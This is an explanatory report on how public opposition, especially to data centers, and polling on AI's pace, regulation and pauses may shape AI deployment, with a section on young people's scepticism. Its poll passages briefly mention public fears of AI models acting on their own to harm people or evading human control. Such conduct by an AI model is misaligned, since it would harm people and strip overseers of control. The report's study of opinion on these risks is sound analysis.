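# How Public Opinion and Backlash Coalitions May Shape the Pace of AI Deployment

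## How public opposition can slow a technology

Backlash is organised public opposition that tries to stop, delay or reverse the spread of a technology. The best-known cases since the Second World War are nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The newest is artificial intelligence (AI), most visibly in the United States, where residents are fighting the construction of data centers, which house the computer chips that AI systems run on. How much this opposition can slow AI depends on which part of AI it affects and whether it leads to more than complaints.

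### Building, releasing and using AI

Deployment pace is how fast companies build and release AI systems and how fast people put them to use. Opponents can slow each separately.

Building AI depends above all on data centers, which companies use to train new models (a model is the trained program behind a chatbot or an image generator) and run existing ones. If permits or power connections come late, a company has less computing power than it planned for. It may then train its next model later, ration or charge more for the current one, or build data centers somewhere else.

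A company releases a model when it lets outsiders use it. Slowing release keeps a finished model inside the company for longer, where staff can go on working with it while the public waits. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download. Nobody can reliably undo such a release, because the copies are on machines the developer does not control.

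The last stage is use, in hospitals, schools, offices and products. A law firm that forbids its staff to draft contracts with a chatbot slows use, and so does a state that bans chatbots from giving legal advice. Neither rule directly affects the training of the next model. Likewise, a county that refuses a data center does not remove chatbots from offices. The claim that a backlash is "slowing AI" therefore means little unless it includes which part of AI is slowing and for how long.

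### From dislike to constraint

Opposition that slows a technology usually develops in five steps. First, people dislike something about the technology. Second, the issue becomes salient, meaning that it affects how they vote and not only how they answer polls. Third, groups organise. Fourth, they find a chokepoint, a step that the technology cannot skip and where opponents can stop it, such as getting a building permit or a place on supermarket shelves. Finally, a legislature passes a law, delay makes the project more expensive, or the company gives up. This process is easier at the local level, because two hundred angry residents can fill a county zoning hearing but have little effect on a national election.

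Dislike is the easiest of these to find, and it is often shallow. Many people keep using technologies they say they distrust. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) notes that businesses sometimes fend off new rules with the tacit support of consumers. The paper also classes the regulation of big technology companies as a "hard issue", meaning that it is complicated, it provokes no gut reaction, and the parties have not yet staked out clear positions for their voters to follow. Opinions on such an issue can shift easily. Dislike may also pass if it reflects people's stage of life or the mood of a few years rather than their generation.

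Far more opposition stalls because too few voters rank the issue among their top concerns. In spring 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in that November's midterm elections. Inflation and the cost of living were chosen by 93% of them, and AI and data centers by 6%, with almost no gap between Democrats and Republicans on AI. These are staffers' guesses about voters, but they are relevant because politicians act on the anger they expect. In the election, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

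### Why widely held opinions often change little

Suppose 70% of a district's voters want stricter rules for chatbots, but only one voter in a hundred would switch candidates over the issue. A legislator who ignores the majority puts about 1% of the vote at risk, while acting on its wishes means a conflict with companies that study every clause of the bill.

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, built a theory of business influence on this kind of imbalance. The book examines the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers bring reorganisations and layoffs, yet the public rarely follows the subject, and parties and legislatures largely stay out of it, so organised managers end up making the rules. Culpepper attributes their influence to superior lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators rather than to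 campaign donations.

In the book's Dutch case, managerial interests dominated a committee on takeover rules, and the committee changed little. *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of the book, explains that this outcome served Dutch business leaders' first priority, which was to defend the mechanisms that protected companies from takeover, so they had no reason to see the committee as a failure, although it could easily look like one.

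The chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010) states the book's main finding that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Mark A. Smith's research on American lobbying is consistent with this. He studied well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's top spenders on lobbying, took a position. American Affairs reports that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, because the issues that unite American business are often ones voters care about.

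Public attention takes away companies' advantage of working unobserved, but they can still win with a good argument or a good slogan. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) compares several Swiss popular votes. Business lost on immigration and executive pay. On an inheritance tax, it stayed united, persuaded the press that the tax would destroy small and medium-sized firms, and helped to turn opinion against the measure.

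The AI industry already fights regulation in public. In Democracy Paradox's interview *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), Culpepper pointed to super PACs, campaign funds that can raise and spend unlimited money, which exist only to attack candidates who want more serious AI regulation. The industry would have less need of them if it were sure of its influence behind the scenes. Culpepper thinks public hostility to AI is largely latent, because people focus on immigration and taxes until some event draws their attention to AI.

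A corporate scandal can be such an event. Culpepper and two co-authors tested this in a 2023 survey experiment with 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants were randomly assigned to read either a neutral article about a retailer or one about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that gained access to data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. On a five-point scale, the scandal article raised support for regulating technology companies by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. It had a larger effect on how important people personally considered the issue, raising this by 0.44 points across the four countries. People on the left and the right moved by similar amounts. Among those who read the scandal article, the share strongly in favour of regulation rose from 36% to 50% for centrists and conservatives and from 53% to 63% for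 progressives.

That is good evidence that anger at a technology company can cross party lines, but weaker evidence about what people then do. The study measured only what people intended to do, and in France and Britain the rise in willingness to protest, sign petitions or contact a representative was too small to be statistically significant. It also didn't follow readers over time, and an issue can quickly become less important to voters. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, 55% of American voters called gun policy extremely important to their vote. Four months later, the figure had dropped by 17 points (Gallup, 2022). But Congress had already passed a gun violence law in June, so a few weeks of attention can be enough if someone has a bill ready.

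### Organising and finding a chokepoint

Even strong public opposition needs people to organise it, for example by booking halls and hiring lawyers. A few people do this work, but everyone who shares their view benefits, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. This problem is worst for harms spread thinly over a whole country, such as a slightly worse job market, and mildest for local ones, such as a noisy building, because the neighbours know who is affected. Groups that oppose the same technology for different reasons can also pool their strength in a backlash coalition. One type, the left-right alliance, joins populists of the left and the right against the same companies or projects. These alliances commonly break up because of party loyalty, once one side's leaders adopt the cause as their own.

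An organised group may still have nothing to block. Software has few chokepoints, since a company can offer a chatbot in a new town without asking the town for anything. A data center needs land, water, electricity and usually a vote by a local board, which helps explain why opposition to AI in general so often targets data centers. Secrecy can keep opponents from using a chokepoint until it is too late. In the Democracy Paradox interview, Culpepper described nondisclosure agreements under which some local governments did not tell residents who was buying the land.

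A win at the chokepoint does not always last. The developer may apply in the next county. Lobbyists may weaken a law after it passes, when the public has stopped watching. A higher level of government may override the laws of a lower one (preemption). Blocking a project therefore slows the technology only to the extent that the project's replacement comes later, costs more or never comes.

### Agreeing on "no"

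People can oppose the same data center for different reasons without having to justify those reasons to one another. A town board voting on whether to allow one might hear from a farmer who fears for the wells, a climate activist who objects to the gas turbines, a small-government conservative who resents the tax break, and a parent who thinks chatbots are bad for children, all asking it to refuse.

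A broad and angry coalition will find it much easier to stop a project than to set terms for it. The same four opponents would want different things from a law. A cooling system that uses hardly any water would satisfy the farmer, who might then drop out. Solar panels would satisfy the activist, and full taxation would satisfy the conservative, but no building standard would satisfy the parent, who objects to the product itself. Each clause would please some members and give the company a chance to settle with them separately. The law must also get through committees, two chambers, an executive and perhaps a court, while a refusal may need only one majority vote at one meeting.

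Backlash can still produce a law, but others have to write it. Culpepper argues that popular anger disciplines politicians but supplies no policy detail. The detail comes from what political scientists call policy entrepreneurs, people who have pushed a proposal for years and act when they see an opportunity. The coalition then only has to approve their draft. Culpepper concedes that laws made this way tend to overshoot, and cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American corporate governance law that followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, as imperfect but responsive to a real public demand. He argues that the excess is removed over time. His interviewer, Justin Kempf, replied that governments often leave bad rules in place and add new ones on top, and the history of American housing gives his view some support.

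Culpepper responded by distinguishing rules that let neighbours block apartment buildings or railways from rules that restrain large companies. He accepts that the first kind is a real problem, but he thinks the United States has too little of the second. Data centers fit this distinction badly because their opponents use the same tools neighbours use, such as zoning and permits, against some of the largest companies in the world.

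### Safety regulation, moratoriums and blunt bans

Successful opposition can produce very different results. One is safety regulation, which allows an activity once the operator meets conditions aimed at its risks. For instance, a state might let hospitals use an AI system to read chest scans if its maker first shows, on ten thousand old scans, that the system misses no more tumours than radiologists do.

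A moratorium is a halt that a government says is temporary, usually while it writes rules. A county might stop issuing data center permits for twelve months so its planners can set limits on noise and water use.

A blunt ban is a prohibition or open-ended halt that applies regardless of any safety measures taken. For example, the same county might permanently forbid all large data centers, including silent ones that use no well water.

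Safety regulation lets a company win approval by meeting requirements, which gives it a reason to make its product safer. A blunt ban leaves the company no way to win approval, so it puts its effort into lawyers or moving elsewhere. Some measures are blunt bans under another name, such as a moratorium that a county keeps renewing without writing any rules, or a safety standard that no product could meet. A ban can still protect people if the thing it stops is harmful in every form. But a ban on data centers blocks them regardless of what the models inside do, so it is a poor way to stop a dangerous model.

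### Other brakes on AI

Backlash is only one of several things that slow a technology. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace at which it changes society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They list political pushback as a bottleneck alongside regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia. Their main example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless they are reformed.

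*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that safety concerns delay adoption wherever mistakes have serious consequences. One of its examples is a sepsis prediction tool from the health-records company Epic, which performed far worse in hospitals than in the company's own tests. A hospital that hesitates because of those results is responding to the tool's performance, which is different from joining a public backlash.

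Kapoor and colleagues think that slowing a technology can allow time to shape what it does, but that it blocks progress when the whole aim is to protect existing arrangements. Their examples of blocked progress are resistance to self-driving cars, which they regard as safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Their article announces a research organisation founded on this outlook, so it is better read as a reasoned position than as an empirical finding.

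If they are right, backlash will be hard to detect in the use of AI, because habit, liability and old computer systems would have slowed adoption anyway. Its effect should be easier to see in data center construction. A company that has the money, chips and customers for a data center has few internal reasons to delay, so if the project is canceled after a local vote, opposition was probably the cause.

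## What the public thinks of AI and wants done about it

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast and that the government should do more to regulate it. Whether they say they want it stopped depends heavily on the other answers a poll offers. People can hold one of these views, or a general dislike of AI, without the others, though headline writers often merge them. For example, a radiologist might love the technology and still want it regulated.

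The best evidence comes from probability surveys, in which pollsters invite people chosen at random, often from a list of home addresses. Opt-in polls are cheaper and use people who have signed up to answer surveys online. Pollsters weight the answers so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age and education, but people who join online panels are probably still more at ease with computers than those who don't.

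### Is AI good for society?

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 38% were more concerned. By the following summer the figure was 52%, and it has hardly changed since: 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. Only 9% in that survey were more excited than concerned.

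Attitudes in Switzerland shifted in a similar way. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 1,500 people in early 2022 and about 1,500 in summer 2023 about using AI in seven kinds of decisions. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. The timing fits the American figures, though two surveys can't prove that ChatGPT caused the change.

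According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on polling with Bentley University, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then climbed back to 39% in 2026, with the steepest rise among adults under 30. Another 52% think it does equal amounts of harm and good, and 9% think it does more good.

On both Pew's and Gallup's main questions, Americans are about as negative about AI as they were in 2023. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*, concluded that polls published up to May 2026 show "a collapse of public opinion", but that description fits only opinion on local data centers, not on AI in general. A sudden loss of faith in the technology therefore doesn't explain the anger of 2026. One possible explanation is that people who already disliked AI now have data centers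 nearby to object to.

The share of people who are negative about AI also depends on whether a poll offers a middle answer. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive one, and 31% expected both equally. An NBC News poll of registered voters a month later, which Alberto includes, found that 57% thought the risks outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the opposite, leaving fewer than one in ten in between. Many of those 57% would probably have chosen a middle answer if the poll had offered one.

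People are also less pessimistic about how AI will affect their own lives. In the Pew survey, 31% expected it to affect them personally for the worse and 23% for the better. Although dislike of AI is widespread, about half of adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024.

### What people worry about

Job loss is one of the most common expectations about AI. Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found 79%, up from 73% a year earlier. Loss of privacy is almost as widely expected, with 71% telling Gottfried and colleagues that AI would make their personal information less secure.

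People who are sure that AI will cut jobs may still care more about something else. The closest thing to a ranking of the public's priorities comes from the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which asked 2,140 adults in September 2026 how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Smaller majorities gave that rating to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Respondents could rate every goal as important, so the answers show what people care about but not what they would give up for it.

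Human control ranks as high as jobs, even though the danger is abstract. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

Distrust of the companies makes the other worries worse. Gallup found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. A parent who trusted the maker of a chatbot might worry less about a child using it. Parents also worry about schooling, where Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a growing number of people think AI does more harm than good.

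People raise power bills mainly as an objection to data centers. In a November 2025 Morning Consult poll that Alberto cites, 58% of voters held data centers at least somewhat responsible for rising household electricity costs. That is smaller than the share who expect job losses, but households get a power bill every month, and utility regulators can act on electricity costs.

These worries call for different remedies. Safety tests might reduce the risk of losing control of a model, but a model that passes every test could still replace a bookkeeper. If people care most about jobs, even good safety regulation may leave much of the opposition in place.

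### Is AI moving too fast?

In the AP-NORC survey, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and a quarter were content with the pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but majorities of both thought development was too fast. Gottfried and colleagues had found similar results in February, with 63% answering "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly". In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was advancing too fast, while a Politico poll in Alberto's compilation found only 44%.

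These questions do not separate building AI from releasing it or using it. When Fox News asked registered voters in early 2026 about the *use* of AI rather than its development, six in ten again said it was moving too quickly. It seems likely that most people don't distinguish between the three and are expressing a feeling that too much is changing at once, though they may want all three to slow down. A politician could satisfy that feeling with a limit on new data centers or a ban on chatbots in primary schools, which would have very different effects on the pace of AI.

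A legislator also can't tell from the answer "too fast" how much people would sacrifice for a slower pace. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

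This is strong support for accepting some delay, though the question's wording helped. "Maintain" suggests that the rules already exist and that someone wants to remove them, and data security is popular even among people who have never thought about AI safety. The question also didn't specify how long the delay would be, and people who would accept six months might not accept six years.

### Should the government regulate it?

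The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed.

In an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter AI regulation even when the question presented it as possibly giving up the American lead. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, used the poll to test a warning that opponents of regulation often give, that strict rules would let China take the lead.

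Support is highest for individual safety measures. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of adults backed making companies publish safety test results, and the same share backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. About 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. Support is this high partly because the measures seem to have few drawbacks for the person answering. It was lower, though still strong, when the AI Policy Institute, a group that argues for AI safety rules, made voters choose between required and voluntary government review of the most capable models. In that poll, 65% chose required review and 22% chose voluntary.

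Although Americans want these rules, Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Labow reports that when AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% trusted neither, more than chose either party.

This distrust could push opposition towards blunter measures. Voters can see for themselves whether a construction ban is working, but to rely on safety regulation they must believe that an agency can judge a model and will stand up to its maker. None of these polls tested that explanation, but it would help explain why the public favours safety rules in surveys and turns up at meetings to demand that construction be refused.

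### Should development stop?

Polls can show either a large majority or a small minority in favour of halting AI. In summer 2025, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* asked 1,509 adults about a proposal, attributed to "some experts", for a temporary pause on AI "that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place". 67% were in favour and 16% were opposed. But people who only wanted stronger regulations had good reason to support the pause, because the question offered no other way to get them.

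AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. Two of the poll's questions included a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proved them safe.

| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation, with users responsible for any illegal activity | 63% | 17% | 20% |
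| Mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no action, but 21% when the alternative was a set of standards. Roughly two in five voters seem to prefer a ban to no action, but standards to a ban. Campaigners for stopping AI and lobbyists against it could therefore each quote an accurate figure to claim that the public agrees with them.

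The institute has an interest in showing that safety standards are popular, and its wording made them sound substantial by saying they would have to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. A vaguer promise of "responsible innovation" might have drawn fewer people away from the ban. The ban was also milder than an unconditional one, since proof of safety would have ended it. Even so, a 42-point difference is too large for wording alone to explain, and CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

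The result matters for politics because legislators decide which alternatives are available. Credible safety rules may satisfy most people who would otherwise accept a ban. But if legislators block every rule, supporting a ban becomes the only way to object, and a ban could gain majority support even if no one becomes more hostile to AI. The institute found a weaker version of the same pattern when it asked about local data centers.

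### Opinion in other countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, including at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals with randomly varied features, to measure how much each feature affects the choice.

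Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply nationally or internationally.

Across all seven countries together, people chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They also preferred governments to firms and international to national rules, but only by about three points each. In the workplace they had no clear preference between governments and firms, while for warfare their preference for international rules was stronger. The countries differed considerably:

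| Country | Preference for safety over innovation | Preferred rule-maker | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Strong | Governments | International |
| Germany | Strong | Governments | International |
| United States | Strong | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Weaker | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Weaker | No clear preference | International |
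| India | Modest | No clear preference | International |
| China | Not statistically significant | Governments | National |

Every proposal in the experiment was some form of regulation, so the experiment didn't measure how many people in these countries would choose a halt or no rules at all. "Regulation" can also mean very different things. Chinese respondents were among the most likely to agree that AI requires regulation, yet they had the weakest preference for safety. Many of them may want the state to direct AI and help it grow rather than hold it back.

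Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India give more weight to growth because their countries have large AI sectors and are at an earlier stage of economic development. The researchers set quotas for age, gender and education, but an online panel in India still misses people who are rarely online, and some Chinese respondents may have avoided answers that seemed to criticise government policy, so the results warrant some caution.

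People who considered AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally more strongly preferred safety to innovation, while left-right position made no difference. Opinion could therefore shift quickly after a serious accident, even in countries where people are now relaxed about AI. Highly educated, high-income respondents in managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety relative to innovation than everyone else. Since legislators and senior officials mostly come from this group, they may underestimate how much caution voters want.

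The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, were the only countries in the study whose people did not favour international rules, which is an obstacle to a global slowdown. Public pressure is therefore more likely to produce separate national limits than a treaty. These limits could slow AI in the countries that adopt them while data centers and customers move to places where voters care more about growth. China could still join an agreement, since its public accepts government control of AI, but the push would probably have to come from its leaders.

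## Whether young people's scepticism about AI will last

Young Americans' opinion of AI has worsened faster than that of any other age group. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in June 2026. If they keep that attitude for life, the electorate may become more hostile to AI as they replace older voters. If they are reacting to a few bad years, or to the difficulties of being young, companies and politicians may be able to wait for the mood to pass.

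### Age, period and cohort effects

An age effect is a change in attitude that comes with a stage of life. For example, many people in their early twenties are looking for a first proper job, and they may worry less about AI once they have a secure one. A period effect is a change across all ages at about the same time, which a serious AI accident might cause. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times. It would be a cohort effect if people who first met chatbots at school still distrusted AI at 60, and people born earlier or later did not at that age.

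A single survey cannot separate age, cohort and period effects. Everyone aged 25 in 2026 was born in 2000 or 2001, so if a survey that year finds that 25-year-olds are angry about AI, researchers cannot tell whether age or birth year is responsible. A single survey also cannot detect a period effect, because that requires comparing answers from different years.

Repeating the survey helps less than one might expect, because birth year always equals survey year minus age. Statisticians call this perfect collinearity: anyone who knows two of the numbers can work out the third. Suppose a researcher describes hostility to AI with the formula

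hostility = (a × age) + (p × survey year) + (c × birth year)

where a, p and c are the sizes of the age, period and cohort effects. Age minus survey year plus birth year is always zero. The researcher can therefore add any number to a and c, subtract the same number from p, and get exactly the same predictions.

If hostility rose by one point a year at every age, a pure period effect would fit perfectly (p is 1, and a and c are 0). So would a combination of age and cohort effects, in which people become one point more hostile with each year of age and each birth year starts one point higher than the one before (a and c are 1, and p is 0). The rise would end with the events behind it under the first explanation, but would continue regardless of events under the second.

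Only straight-line trends have this problem. If hostility jumps at all ages in one particular year, repeated surveys will show it, and they will also show a generation that differs from both older and younger ones. To explain a straight-line trend, researchers have to assume something, such as that people's views stop changing with age after 40, or that birth year makes no difference among people born in the same decade, and their results are only as reliable as that assumption. Interviewing the same people several times can show who has changed their mind, but not whether they changed because they got older or because times changed.

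### How quickly Gen Z changed its mind

Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) describes a survey of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 (Generation Z), conducted with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures in February and March 2026. The share who said AI made them feel excited had fallen from 36% to 22% in a year. Hopefulness had fallen from 27% to 18%, and anger had risen from 22% to 31%. Anxiety was steady at 42%, and curiosity was the most common of the five feelings, at 49%.

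Generational replacement, in which younger people take the place of older ones, cannot explain this drop in excitement. Gen Z is defined by birth year, so its members in 2026 were the same people as in 2025, a year older. Even if the comparison had instead covered the same ages in both years, only about a sixteenth of the group would have changed, as one birth year joined and another left. If everyone who left had been excited and nobody who joined was, excitement would have fallen by about 6 points, less than half the actual drop.

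Growing a year older can't explain the 14-point drop in excitement either. If each year of age lowered excitement by 14 points, 29-year-olds would be 210 points less excited than 14-year-olds, which is impossible on a scale of 0 to 100. Something about 2025 and early 2026 must have changed young people's minds, and a period effect like this can reverse as quickly as it appeared.

Changes in use do not explain why young people changed their minds about AI. In 2026, 51% used it at least once a week, about the same as a year earlier. Among daily users, 18% are angry about AI, compared with 59% of those who never use it. This gap does not show that hostility will fade as more people try AI, because people who dislike it also avoid it, which would produce the same pattern. Daily users' excitement also fell by 18 points in the year, more than the average for the whole group.

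Some of their complaints are about how well AI works. The share who agreed that AI tools can help them finish work faster fell by 10 points to 56%. Among those with jobs, 69% would have more trust in work done without AI, while 28% would have more in work done with its help. Better products might win these people over. But eight in ten thought it at least somewhat likely that AI makes it harder to learn, and better products are less likely to ease that worry, because a tool that does homework perfectly leaves students even less to practise.

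### Are the young the most hostile?

Young people are not more sceptical about AI than older people on Pew Research Center's main question. The table gives the percentage of each age group who said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
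| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Until 2025, young adults were the age group least concerned about AI and the oldest adults were the most concerned. Young adults are now about as concerned as their elders, but not clearly more so. They are still more likely to be excited, at 11% against 4% of people aged 65 and over.

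The table also helps explain why concern among all adults has hardly changed since 2023. Concern rose by 13 points among the under-30s but fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64, so the two changes largely cancelled out. News stories about a backlash among young people rarely mention the fall in the older group.

Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI's potential impact on society* (2026) found that young adults were more likely than older groups to expect AI to have a negative effect on society and on themselves over the next 20 years. The Indian news site ThePrint gives the figures for society as 48% of under-30s and 40% of all adults. In Gallup's poll with Bentley University, 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. Only 27% of under-30s had thought so in 2024. The eight-point gap in both polls is moderate, and it is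 too recent to give much sign of how long it will last.

Young people also worry about different things. Pew Research Center reports that they largely expect AI to make human connection and creativity harder to find. They are just as likely to say that chatbots hurt their own creativity as that chatbots help it, which is not true of older Americans. But their views on jobs are close to the average. Among under-30s, 73% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. The share is almost the same among people aged 30 to 64.

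Their distrust of companies has grown too. Gallup found that the share of under-30s with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in one year. This distrust may matter more for regulation than their general mood does, because people who don't believe a company's promises have more reason to want a law.

### How slowly generations replace each other

Even a large gap between generations changes national opinion slowly. Suppose new adults replace 1.6% of the electorate each year and are 15 points more negative about AI than the people who leave it. Average opinion moves by 1.6% of 15 points, or 0.24 points a year. After ten years, the electorate is 2.4 points more negative, which is within the margin of error of most polls.

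Concern among all American adults rose by 14 points between December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and the following summer. Generational replacement, at a quarter of a point a year, would take almost 60 years to have the same effect.

The assumed 15-point gap is also generous, because the people who leave the electorate are mostly old, and on Pew's main question over-65s are 4 points more concerned than under-30s. On today's figures, generational replacement would make the electorate very slightly less concerned each year. It would make the country more hostile to AI only if the young stayed unusually negative for decades and the people they replaced were much less concerned than Pew finds them now.

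Unlike events, generational replacement keeps moving opinion in the same direction, and a shift of two or three points can decide a close referendum. But for a company planning a data center for 2029, a year of events that turn the public against AI is a much greater risk than a new generation of voters.

### The impressionable years

The main reason to expect the anger of 2026 to last is the impressionable years hypothesis, which holds that people's political attitudes change easily in late adolescence and early adulthood and become much more stable afterwards. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested it in a well-known 1989 paper, using American election studies that interviewed the same people more than once. They found that attitudes changed most among the youngest adults.

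Researchers define these years differently. *Atomkraft, ja tak?* (Hedegaard and Kongshøj, 2025), a study of nuclear power, uses ages 15 to 25, while other work it cites uses 14 to 24 or 12 to 29. It also cites studies that followed individuals through life and found their values and ideologies fairly stable.

People who were 15 to 25 when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 are now about 19 to 29. Today's young adults therefore first encountered modern AI at the age when, according to the hypothesis, impressions are most likely to last.

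There are two problems with applying this to AI. One is that the hypothesis also implies that young people's opinions are the easiest to change now. A 20-year-old who turned against AI last year has several impressionable years left in which to change their mind again. Young people's political preferences can shift quickly. Hopkins (2026), in *The Youth Are Swinging Against the GOP*, notes that voters under 30 preferred Kamala Harris to Donald Trump by between 11 and 19 points in 2024, the best Republican result among the young in a presidential election for 20 years. In a Harvard poll of October 2026, likely voters of that age preferred Democrats for Congress by 37 points. A presidential vote and a poll about Congress are not quite comparable, but a shift of at least 18 points in two years does not suggest that their opinions are settled.

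Older people's views of AI have not been stable either. Concern among Americans aged 50 to 64 rose by 18 points between 2021 and 2023 and then fell by 12. Party loyalty lasts partly because friends, family and regular elections reinforce it. Unless AI becomes part of party identity, opinions about it will get much less reinforcement, and the product itself changes every few months.

### Did scepticism about nuclear power last?

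The best evidence that early opposition to a technology can have a lasting effect comes from Denmark. Protesters mobilised against nuclear power there from about 1975, and in 1985 a majority in parliament forced the government to drop it from energy planning. The subject then disappeared from Danish politics until 2022. Hedegaard and Kongshøj surveyed 4,873 Danes that year and compared the 4,250 who gave a valid answer other than "don't know" with respondents to election surveys from 1979 and 1981. All the surveys asked whether nuclear power would be necessary for Denmark to meet its future energy needs.

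Danes born between 1950 and 1970, who were young during the protests, were the most opposed to nuclear power. Their support was 0.30 points lower on a five-point scale than that of Danes born between 1990 and 2004. Those born before 1950 did not differ from the youngest. If people turned against nuclear power as they aged, the oldest should have been the most opposed, so this pattern fits a cohort effect better than an age effect. The earlier surveys also support a cohort effect. In 1979 and 1981, older Danes were more favourable to nuclear power than younger ones. By 2022 the order had reversed, although the differences between ten-year age groups were then too small to be statistically significant.

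The effect was strongest among left-wing voters. Among Danes born between 1950 and 1970, they scored 1.55 points lower on support for nuclear power than centre-right voters. Among the youngest Danes, the difference was only 0.44. Hedegaard and Kongshøj suggest that older left-wing voters learned about nuclear power as an environmental danger, whereas younger ones are hearing about it as a possible answer to climate change. On this account, a cohort continues to see a technology in terms of the debate that was going on when it first paid attention. Young people today are hearing about AI mostly in connection with jobs, cheating and creativity, and those associations might last longer than their current level of anger.

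The researchers acknowledge that a survey from one year cannot prove a cohort effect. The effect they found was also much too small to keep the country opposed to nuclear power. The generation of the protests remained more sceptical than others, but the share of Danes who disagreed that nuclear power would be necessary fell from 61% in 1981 to 34% in 2022, and the share who agreed rose from 31% to 43%.

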